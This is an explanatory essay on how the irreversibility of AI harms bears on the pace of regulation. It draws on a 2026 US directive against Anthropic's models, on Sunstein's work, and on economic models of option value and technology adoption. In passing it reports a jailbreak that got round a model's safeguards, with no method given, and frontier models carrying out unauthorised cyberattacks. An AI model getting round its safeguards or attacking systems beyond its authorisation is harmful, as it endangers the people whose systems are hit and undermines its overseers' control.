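# How the irreversibility of harms should shape the pace of AI regulation

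## The choice between speed and durable institutions

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, orders and agreements that limit how companies build and use AI systems. Much of the debate about this regulation is about timing. Some of the harms that people fear from AI would be irreversible, meaning that nobody could undo them, or that undoing them would be so expensive or slow that nobody would do it. Many people take this as a reason to regulate at once. Others reply that only durable, competent and accountable institutions can govern AI, and that such institutions take years to build.

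Suppose a government learns that a new model may be dangerous, but its only evidence is a demonstration and the word of some experts. It can stop the model this month by executive order. Or it can ask the legislature for an agency able to judge such models, then spend some years hiring staff and buying computers while the model and its successors go into use.

Something close to this happened in the United States on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in order to comply (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). The trigger was a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards.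 According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), a trusted partner had told the government that the trick gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, which experts credit with exploiting software flaws at an unprecedented pace. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow, claimed that other public models could find the same flaws, and complained that the company had received only verbal evidence. The Commerce Department lifted the controls eighteen days after the directive.

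Anthropic is not a neutral source, and it says the government's letter gave no details. Outsiders therefore have little information to judge whether the order prevented a wave of attacks or needlessly took a safe product from its users. Gold saw the episode as evidence that the country had no consistent regulatory framework for AI.

### Two positions

Fast action means imposing binding limits on AI soon, using existing powers and knowledge. Its supporters argue that a rough limit now is better than a refined one later because some losses are permanent. If a government wrongly blocks a harmless model, customers lose some months and the company loses some money, but officials can reverse the decision. They cannot reverse the deaths that may follow if they wrongly allow a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's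 worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI beyond the human level) to Russian roulette. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence permanently, told the Senate that it was "insane to continue building" a technology that many experts believe nobody can control.

Institution-building means creating the laws, agencies, expertise, courts and public consent that let a state govern AI for decades. People who put it first may fear AI just as much as those who put speed first. They think a hurried government will handle the danger badly, because officials who cannot test models will block safe ones and allow dangerous ones, and a power that rests on one office can lapse with the next election or be used to punish a company over a grievance. Whatever restrains AI in 2040 will need trained staff, legal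 authority and public trust, which cannot be created in a month. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued in September 2026 that Congress cannot rush AI legislation, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported. Some of the loudest complaints about haste have come from industry. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relayed a Politico report that executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now thought his ad hoc crackdown was worse than anything President Biden had proposed. These executives have money at stake, but people with no financial interest can also object to improvised process.

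Few people hold either position without qualification. Anthropic obeyed the June directive but objected to it in a statement that also supported a government power to block unsafe deployments under "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, which campaigns to halt all development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He told AP that a halt would give a slow Congress time to write good law. Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Most participants therefore disagree about how much of the institution has to exist before the first binding limit.

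### The tools

The legal tools available to a government determine what it can do quickly. To pass a statute, a law made by the legislature, in the United States, both chambers of Congress must agree and the president must sign, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, the minority's right to prolong debate. A statute can create an agency, fund it, and attach penalties to its decisions, and no other legal tool can do all three.

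An executive order is a president's written instruction to the government's own departments. It needs no vote, so a president can issue one in a day, but it draws on powers that the constitution or a statute already grants. Where no law obliges a company to cooperate, the government can only ask it to. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June 2026 order under which the government asks AI companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release.

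An agency rule, by contrast, binds companies directly, because a statute gives the agency the power to make it. Agencies usually publish a draft and take comments first, but they can shorten that wait by issuing an interim rule. The Commerce Department issued one on 16 November 2026 to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

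A licence requirement bars someone from doing a particular thing until an authority agrees. The June controls worked this way. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed special licences to export the two models. According to the Secretary, the company had agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

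A pause stops an activity for a fixed time or until somebody meets a condition. It can be a statute, an order or an agreement among companies, and its force depends on which of these it is.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed an AI accord with Trump in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and that the White House announced they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed both dates would face no legal penalty.

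The quick tools are narrow, designed for other purposes, or unenforceable, and the only tool that can establish a lasting regulator is the slowest. Much of the disagreement between the two positions comes from this tradeoff.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem of when to control a new technology predates the debate over AI, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his observation that early in a technology's life, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so, and that by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". A young technology keeps changing, and its effects show only once people deploy it widely and rearrange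 their work around it. By then firms, employees and customers all have a stake in keeping it. Entrenchment need not take decades. One of Anthropic's objections in June was that the government was recalling a product already deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Supporters of fast action treat the difficulty of changing an established industry as the decisive part of the dilemma. They accept that a government acting early knows little, but would rather it make mistakes while it can still make a difference. Supporters of institution-building treat the early lack of knowledge as decisive, because a government that does not know what to look for will control the wrong thing even if it has the power to act. The first group still has to explain how officials who know little would choose a sensible limit, and the second how a competent agency that arrives late would change an industry that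 has had years to become entrenched.

Read strictly, the dilemma would make every technology uncontrollable. The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that some forty years of environmental and safety regulation refute that version. Industrial democracies put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cleaned them up. Parson thinks they succeeded because the harm came about in a familiar way even where the technology was new, as when a new kind of engine emits gases that regulators already know. They also did well with reactors and airliners, where the risk was hard to calculate but competent organisations could build in layers of precaution. They have done worse with newly identified mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people and governments respond to an invention, and with capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and poorly defined.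 General-purpose AI looks more like the hard cases, though it helps that only a small number of companies build frontier models.

Parson counts a pattern in which regulation lags and then catches up as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change occurs during the lag. The history of the car therefore supports patience only about damage that a later law can repair.

Collingridge did not conclude that governments should simply act early. The remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from his work include keeping options open, making technologies tolerant of error, managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Most of them protect the ability to change course later, and economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

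### Three clocks

The common complaint that regulation cannot "keep up" with AI conflates how fast AI improves, how fast governments make laws, and how fast institutions become competent.

The speed of AI development gets the most attention. AP reported in December 2026 that two years earlier the public knew AI mainly as a research aid and image generator. By the time of the report, frontier models were solving complex multistep problems on their own and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

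Legislation is much slower than executive action, which is why people in a hurry turn to executive power. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI safety bill in November 2023, and according to WLRN they were still revising it in September 2026. The June directive reached Anthropic late one afternoon, and the company announced the shutdown the same day.

Neither fast nor slow regulation determines how long it takes to build competence. Parson divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, and a country can have some of these without the others. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is well respected and has the expertise, but it lacks the authority to test models without companies' consent. According to a September 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq, Anthropic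 declined to submit one major model, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release. In June the US Commerce Department had the authority, but Anthropic disputed whether it had the expertise.

Competence can also decline. The former US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice, and WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expected Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff had affected its capacity and independence. Announcing a new body does not create competence either. In October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

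AI development, lawmaking and the building of regulatory expertise move at different speeds, which both advocates of fast legislation and those who would wait for institutions overlook. Congress could pass a statute in a week, but the new agency would still open without staff, so fast legislation alone is not enough. A government can forbid something long before it becomes good at judging it, so binding limits need not wait the years it takes to build institutions. Campaigners for a pause want to slow AI development until law and expertise catch up. That works only if developers everywhere slow down, or if the ones who do not are far enough behind.

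### Late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". The European Union has a broad AI Act, but the United States has no comprehensive federal statute, and in early December AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what one should contain. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, but they will lack the votes to end a filibuster or override a veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) observed that Congress is therefore unlikely to enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature.

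## What makes a harm irreversible, and when that justifies acting before proof

Much of the case for regulating AI quickly rests on the claim that some of its harms are irreversible, but "irreversible" is hard to define. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, the country can never recover the use it would have had of the oil during that time. By this standard, banning an AI model is as irreversible as releasing it, so irreversibility is no basis for choosing between them.

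Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm mean one of two narrower things. The first is lost flexibility. A government that lets loggers clear an old forest cannot later decide to keep it. Because it may learn later that the forest was worth more than the timber, it should be willing to pay something to keep the choice open. The second is the loss of something unique. When a species of tiger dies out, people do not think of the loss as a sum of money, and no sum would replace it. Sunstein does not conclude that unique things are infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions for their children and not others, and nobody infers from this that they think money could replace their children.

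Lost flexibility is a reason to spend more on precaution, and in principle we can calculate how much more. The uniqueness of a loss doesn't give us such a figure, but it can be a reason not to treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, extends both ideas to public health, including avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics, and holds that they fit different problems. Both apply to AI. A death is a unique loss even if it leaves every policy option open. A company gives up flexibility when it publishes a model for anyone to download, whether or not anyone is ever harmed.

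### Permanent, enormous, or expensive to undo

Under the working definition, a harm is irreversible if it is impossible, too costly or too slow to undo. Undoing a harm means restoring the earlier state of affairs. Lost time alone does not count, so the definition excludes hours spent playing tennis.

Under this definition, an irreversible harm can be any size. A catastrophic harm is a very large loss, whether or not anyone can undo it, and harms often have one property without the other. Sunstein's example of a small irreversible loss is a wisdom tooth, which does not grow back but is too minor to need a government policy. A cyberattack that closed a country's banks for a week might be catastrophic, yet the banks would reopen. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) therefore proposes separate principles for the two. Irreversible harms call for extra care because later decision-makers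 will know more, while catastrophic harms call for it partly because people underestimate very large, unlikely losses. Campaigners who use the two words interchangeably draw on both arguments without showing that either applies.

The definition also groups harms that are impossible to undo with harms that are too costly to undo, and Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates them. People can replant some forests at great expense, but they cannot replace one that took 60 million years to form or revive the dead. The difference still matters to a regulator, because preparation can lower the cost of undoing some harms but cannot make a death reversible. For example, a hospital that keeps paper procedures and drills its staff in them can drop a faulty AI system at far lower cost than one that does not.

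### Hard cases

Suppose investigators agree that a chatbot encouraged someone's suicide. The death is irreversible, and compensating the family does not undo it. But the company can retrain the chatbot or take it offline the same day, so a regulator who acts after the first death can prevent the next one. A reversible decision led to an irreversible loss, as with most deaths from ordinary products. Sunstein treats deaths like these as a matter of how serious the harm is. Governments should do more to prevent pollution that kills 200 people than pollution that makes 200 people ill, because death is worse, but this needs no special theory of irreversibility. The chatbot case supports strict safety duties and a quick response, but it does not show that the government had to act before it knew anything.

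Published weights are close to the opposite case. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer posts them for download, copies end up on machines it cannot control or find. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because it still controlled access to them. A developer that had published its weights could not have done the same. Publishing is irreversible, but the harm is only possible. The model may be harmless, and its benefits would be just as permanent. The regulator has to choose before anyone knows whether the model is harmful, which is the situation the idea of lost flexibility describes.

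Schools are harder to classify. Suppose a country's schools hand marking, lesson planning and tutoring to AI for fifteen years. The education ministry could still physically withdraw it, but the teachers who could manage without it have retired, their successors never learned how, and no minister wants to spend a decade rebuilding the old system. This is lock-in, a state of affairs that sustains itself and is hard to change later. Lock-in has a psychological side too. Sunstein cites a 1989 opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, suggested that officials have an instinct against tearing down what they have already built.

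Asking whether anybody would undo the change is not enough to identify an irreversible harm, because nobody would take electricity out of schools either, and electricity is not a harm. The definition has to separate people who find it too expensive or difficult to go back from people who do not want to. One way is to ask whether they would go back if it took no money or effort. If they would, those obstacles are trapping them. If they would not, the change is probably just popular, and critics who call it irreversible harm still have to show the harm. This test is imperfect, because people who grew up with AI tutors may be poor judges of what the tutors replaced.

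Some harms become irreversible gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" path to catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller disruptions weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and rights violations have been eroding trust and institutions for years. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, and governments that might once have cooperated are too distrusted and too busy with problems at home to do so.

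The society could have recovered from any one of the earlier disruptions, but it gradually lost its ability to recover. An official who checked whether each new product's harms were reversible could therefore answer yes every time and still be wrong about their combined effect. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic disruption showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but weaker evidence that they are permanent, since most economies recovered. She recommends a network of monitoring bodies for accumulative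 harm and central control of advanced AI development for decisive harm. Accumulative harm is a reason to start measuring early, but it is much less useful for deciding which product to stop this year.

Human extinction meets every version of the definition, because nobody could restore what was lost, nothing could replace it, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Kasirzadeh follows the philosopher Toby Ord in counting as existential both extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The second category is much less certain than the first, because calling a decline unrecoverable means predicting what people will be unable to do for centuries. The definition cannot settle whether the loss of democracy could be permanent in this sense, because that depends on how regimes end.

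### What it is worth to wait

The calculation behind lost flexibility goes back to 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published one version and Claude Henry another. In Sunstein's account, Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting. If the authorities are unsure what the forest is worth and can learn more, they should lower the expected benefits of logging to account for the options it would destroy. The argument holds even for authorities who aren't cautious and care only about the average result.

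Economists call this amount quasi-option value, which an OECD text on cost-benefit analysis defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn. A regulator who will know no more next year than today doesn't have this reason to wait, even if the decision is permanent.

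In a hypothetical example, a product yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, unless it is harmful, which has a probability of 0.2. A harmful product still yields 1 in the first period but does 6 units of harm in the second. The regulator can allow the product's release, ban it permanently, or delay it for one period, by the end of which the regulator will know whether it is harmful.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
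|---|---|---|
| Release that nobody can reverse | 1 + (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 6) | 0.6 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 |
| Hold for one period, then release if safe | 0 + (0.8 × 1) | 0.8 |
| Release that the regulator can reverse in time | 1 + (0.8 × 1) | 1.8 |

Holding the product back for the first period is the best of the three options. It gives up that period's benefit but avoids the one-in-five chance of losing 6. An analyst who compared only release with a permanent ban would choose release, since 0.6 is more than nothing. The hold is better only because the release is irreversible. If the regulator could withdraw a harmful product before the second period, immediate release would be worth 1.8, and a hold would give up the first period's benefit for no gain.

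Irreversibility therefore supports a temporary hold here, but not a permanent ban, which would throw away the flexibility that the hold protects. Making release reversible produces the largest gain in the table, 1.2, while the hold improves on irreversible release by only 0.2. This suggests that AI regulators should look hard at ways to keep a product recallable before stopping it altogether. For example, customers could use a model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights.

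The chance to learn is worth 0.8 to a regulator who has held the product back, because holding it back gains nothing without learning, but it is worth nothing to one who has allowed an irreversible release and can no longer act on what is learned. Over the whole decision, it raises the best available result by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.8. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed more generally that option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision. He also found that some conclusions need changing when the choice is a matter of degree, as it often is for real regulators, who can allow a model to some users and not others.

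The result is also fragile. If the hold has only some chance of revealing the truth, that chance must exceed 75 per cent for the hold to beat immediate release. If the product yields 1.3 in the first period instead of 1, release is worth 0.9 and the hold is a mistake. Supporters of a pause should therefore explain what people will learn during it, and whether they can learn it just by waiting, without wider use of the product. Someone must also review the hold. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, draws on research on business investment to warn that a chance to decide later is an option only if someone has a credible right to use it and will face a real decision.

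Under this reasoning, a larger possible loss is not enough by itself to justify a permanent ban, such as the one on superintelligence that Senator Sanders wants. If the loss is 6,000 instead of 6, immediate release becomes a terrible idea, but a hold that reveals the truth is still worth 0.8. Now suppose testing is imperfect, so some chance of harm remains even after the product passes every test. With a loss of 6, release in the second period is worthwhile as long as that chance is below one in seven. With a loss of 6,000, the chance has to be below about one in 6,000. If no test could ever give that much assurance, the product should stay off the market. Advocates of a lasting ban therefore have to argue both that the possible loss is very large and that tests can't make the remaining risk small enough. Even then, lawmakers would do well to keep the power to lift the ban if testing improves.

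Sunstein gives a different argument for permanence, which he calls precommitment value. People are sometimes better off without a choice, like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A government that expects to give in to industry pressure or its own short-sightedness may want to bind itself now. This argument has some force for AI, because companies with a great deal of money at stake will still be lobbying in ten years. But it is an argument against flexibility, so nobody can consistently use it to defend a permanent ban while also defending that ban as a way of keeping options open. A government that binds itself also cannot correct a rule that proves harmful.

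### The precautionary principle

International law had a principle for acting before proof long before anyone proposed one for AI. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

This version of the precautionary principle says only that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective measures. It leaves open how strong the evidence must be and what the government should then do. Because it covers "serious or irreversible" damage, serious damage can qualify even if it is reversible. A French law of 1995, the Loi Barnier, is stricter on this point. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote it as referring to "large and irreversible damages" and requiring that precaution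 come "at an acceptable cost". They describe the principle as "devoid of practical content" and look to economics for an interpretation.

Sunstein's answer is the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an option to prevent it later, either by spending money or by imposing a restriction that keeps future choices open. He says the right amount to spend or restrict depends on the details and that no algorithm will produce it. His companion principle for catastrophes rests partly on the worry that politicians may delay without good reason when the burdens of precaution fall now and the benefits arrive long after they have left office.

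Other versions of the precautionary principle go much further than Rio's. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, which Sunstein quotes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, activities "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand their potential harms. In 1998, a meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin agreed that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof, and did not limit this to serious or irreversible threats. Applied to AI, the Wingspread rule would keep a model off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe, even if the possible harm was small or repairable.

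### When every course is dangerous

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. Requiring long trials before approving a drug protects patients if the drug is bad, but if it works, other patients die while they wait. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in public water may raise bills until some households switch to private wells, which contain more arsenic.

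Spending on regulation may cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein reports estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million spent, though he stresses that researchers dispute both the figures and the mechanism. A proposed American standard for arsenic would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. By the most pessimistic estimate, that spending could cause about 30 deaths a year. But the old standard might have been causing more than 100. A principle requiring the government to avoid any small chance of serious harm would rule out both standards.

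The objection largely applies to AI too. If a model would help chemists find a treatment a year sooner, some patients who die during a one-year hold would have lived without it. Their deaths are as irreversible as any that the model might cause. An advocate of fast action therefore cannot reply that a hold protects lives and sacrifices only profits, unless that is true of the product in question.

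Holding back a release and allowing it can both cause irreversible losses, but a hold is easier to undo. A government that learns its hold is causing deaths can lift it within a week and prevent more, whereas nobody can recall published weights. This favours the hold when the expected losses are otherwise similar. It does not outweigh a large, well-documented benefit from release, and a hold that lasts for years can do more damage than the release it prevents.

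The people who lose by keeping the option open may also not be the ones who want it open. Sunstein's example is genetically modified food, whose risks worry people in rich countries but which would mainly benefit people in poor ones. The same could happen if wealthy governments hold back an AI tutor or diagnostic tool that would have been most useful where teachers and doctors are scarce.

### Two irreversibilities

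Regulation can be hard to reverse too, and the economist Robert Pindyck (2001) analyzes how this affects its timing in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy imposes sunk costs, which are a reason to regulate later. If the science changes, for example, a power station cannot recover the money it spent on equipment to clean its emissions. Environmental damage can also be permanent, so a policy that prevents it brings what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit, which is a reason to regulate sooner. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* finds the same two opposing effects.

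In the invented example, a regulator who waits holds the product back, whereas in Pindyck's model, waiting means letting the pollution continue. Option value favors whichever choice is easier to reverse, so it can support either regulating or leaving things alone.

Pindyck compares spending $2 billion now on a policy that ends a source of pollution with waiting ten years to decide. Each ton of the pollutant initially does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, that figure either rises to $30 or falls to $10, with equal probability. A conventional analysis favours adopting the policy now by $0.5 billion. But if the government can delay, waiting is worth $87 million more than acting now, because the government may learn that it doesn't need to spend the money.

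Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. When Pindyck halves the rate at which the pollutant disappears, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. When he restores the original rate but lets society recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost if it cancels the policy, acting now is better by $98 million. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured their equivalents for AI. But they show that the case for early regulation depends on how easily the government can cancel it as well as on how permanent the harm would be.

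Pindyck also finds that greater uncertainty about future damage can strengthen the case for waiting, which challenges the argument that the less anyone knows about AI, the sooner governments should act. When he widens the range of future damage to between $0 and $40 a ton but keeps the average at $20, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. The chance that the threat turns out to be small is still one in two, but the government would then regret an expensive policy more, because the pollution would have done no damage at all from the tenth year on. This holds in his base case, where nobody can recover the policy's cost. When 90 per cent of the cost is recoverable, the wider range makes no difference and acting now is still better. The model also assumes that a government that waits can still stop further damage ten years later, so it is of little use for judging a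 harm that could be complete by then.

Pindyck counts a cost as recoverable if it stops when the policy stops. Most of the cost of a short hold on an AI model is recoverable in this sense, because the developer loses revenue during the hold but keeps the model and can resume sales afterwards. A law that made every developer rebuild its data centres would impose sunk costs, as would a long ban that drove research teams to disperse or move abroad. Concern about irreversible harm and concern about sunk policy costs can therefore both support an early limit on something nobody could recall, if the limit can be cancelled at little cost.

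### What survives the objection

The strong precautionary principle fails because it would prohibit every activity with an unproven risk, including precautions, which carry unproven risks of their own. This objection does not apply to the Rio Declaration's weaker claim that a government may act on a danger it cannot yet prove. Sunstein, a critic of the strong version, calls such weaker versions "unobjectionable and important".

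American courts have some practice in weighing irreversible harm without a blanket rule. For years, some appeals courts presumed that environmental harm was irreparable and tended to order projects to stop. They made an exception where stopping would also do irreparable harm, as when closing a logging road would leave diseased trees to infect a forest. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides, while accepting that environmental damage is often permanent. Two years later, Breyer wrote an opinion on a law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before committing to a project. He thought courts should often halt a project until the study is done, because an agency that has already begun building will not read it with an open mind.

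Breyer's reasoning applies to AI better than the strong principle does. There is a good case for acting before proof when a decision would be hard to reverse, the possible harm is large enough to matter, and a delay is likely to bring information that could change the decision. The value of that information must also outweigh the harm from the delay, including the loss of lives the product might have saved. These conditions don't require proof that the product is dangerous, but each needs some evidence, and the claim that the harm would be irreversible supports only the first.

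The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models met these conditions only in part. The controls were easy to cancel, but Anthropic could also have withdrawn both models, because they were still on its own servers. An attack carried out in those weeks might still have done permanent damage. Outsiders also cannot tell what the government hoped to learn while the controls lasted.

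## Whether regulators learn by waiting or by allowing use

A temporary hold on AI is worthwhile only if it brings useful information, so the case for slowing down depends on how people discover AI's dangers. They may learn by waiting, as time passes and researchers run tests, even if use doesn't spread. Or they may learn by use, if the dangers stay hidden until more people have the technology. Economists have modelled both cases since 2023, and they give conflicting advice about pace, largely because they assume different things about learning.

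### A disaster that time reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched can go back, while others are stuck with the new technology and its damage for good. Their example of a stuck sector is secondary education, where schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

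Let μ be the probability society assigns to a disaster coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so that a coming disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, then 20 years without a disaster bring μ down to about 8 per cent. The number of sectors that have switched doesn't affect how fast μ falls, so society learns purely by waiting.

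Acemoglu and Lensman then ask when a planner who cares about the whole of society should switch a sector. Before any disaster, the answer is as soon as

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₒ and Qₙ are the productivity of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching now, and the right side is the expected loss from a disaster. The chance of a disaster each year is μλ, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back after one.

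The bracket is what a stuck sector loses. Its first part is the present value of everything the old technology would have produced, where gₒ is that technology's growth rate and ρ is society's discount rate. The second part, subtracted from the first, is the value of what the sector gets instead, which is the new technology's output minus its damage, δ, growing at the rate gₙ. Acemoglu and Lensman focus on cases where the damage is at least as large as the output, so being stuck is no better than producing nothing.

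Irreversibility is the only reason to wait in this model. If η were zero, the right side would also be zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive.

Faster growth makes the new technology more attractive but can also be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises with capability, since an AI that writes better can also write better disinformation. Damage therefore grows quickly in a sector that can't stop using a fast-growing technology. Fast growth also puts most of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of it.

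In a working paper with the same title, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) give a numerical example. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, society discounts the future at 4 per cent, and μ and λ start at the values above. Half of the sectors that have switched would be unable to switch back after a disaster, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

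With these numbers, the condition implies that adoption of the faster technology should start earlier and finish later. The first sectors should adopt it after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower technology. But by year 40, only 30 per cent of sectors should have adopted it, compared with 78 per cent for the slower one.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that stuck sectors remain stuck forever. Damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent annually has a present value of about 71. At 3.8 per cent growth, the present value is 500, and half of that comes from damage more than 340 years away. If people could repair the harm within a few decades, most of the reason for the slower schedule would disappear.

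The assumption about learning is also odd in this example, because society becomes steadily more confident that the new technology is safe during the first 9 or 18 years, when no sector uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman say they chose the assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They list learning from early adopters as a subject for future work.

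Acemoglu and Lensman's case for regulation doesn't depend on the exact schedule. Firms count only part of the damage they do to others, so they adopt the technology too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, because a use such as pervasive disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would have to know how much damage each sector could do. A cruder rule bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the rest unrestricted. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage they do.

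### Harm that only use reveals

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead assumes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that people can discover a technology is harmful only by using it.

Gans's model has two periods. Full use of the technology brings a benefit b in each period, and also does damage d, larger than b, if the technology is harmful. The regulator initially believes the technology is harmful with probability μ. A share x of the economy uses the technology in the first period. If the technology is harmful, x is also the chance that the regulator finds out before the second period, so the regulator is certain to discover the harm under full use and cannot discover it if no one uses the technology. Here δ no longer stands for damage but for the discount factor, which is how much a unit of benefit in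 the second period counts compared with one in the first.

Suppose first that people can stop using the technology. Full adoption at once is worth b − μd in the first period. By the second period the regulator knows the truth and continues only if the technology is harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b. The total is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

As an example with numbers that are not from Gans, let the benefit be 1, the damage 4 and the discount factor 0.9. The limit is then 1.9/4.9, or about 39 per cent. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow the technology only up to 25 per cent, where the benefit equals the expected damage. Between 25 and 39 per cent, a regulator who can learn accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is worth keeping.

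Now suppose that whoever adopts the technology in the first period is stuck with it. If harm appears, use stays at x. If none appears, the regulator extends the technology to everyone. The expected value is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first term is the value of using the technology in a share x of the economy and then in all of it, whatever happens. The second is the value of learning, which arises because the regulator discovers harm with probability μx and can then spare the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted. This value is highest when half the economy has adopted and falls to zero at full adoption, when nobody is left to spare.

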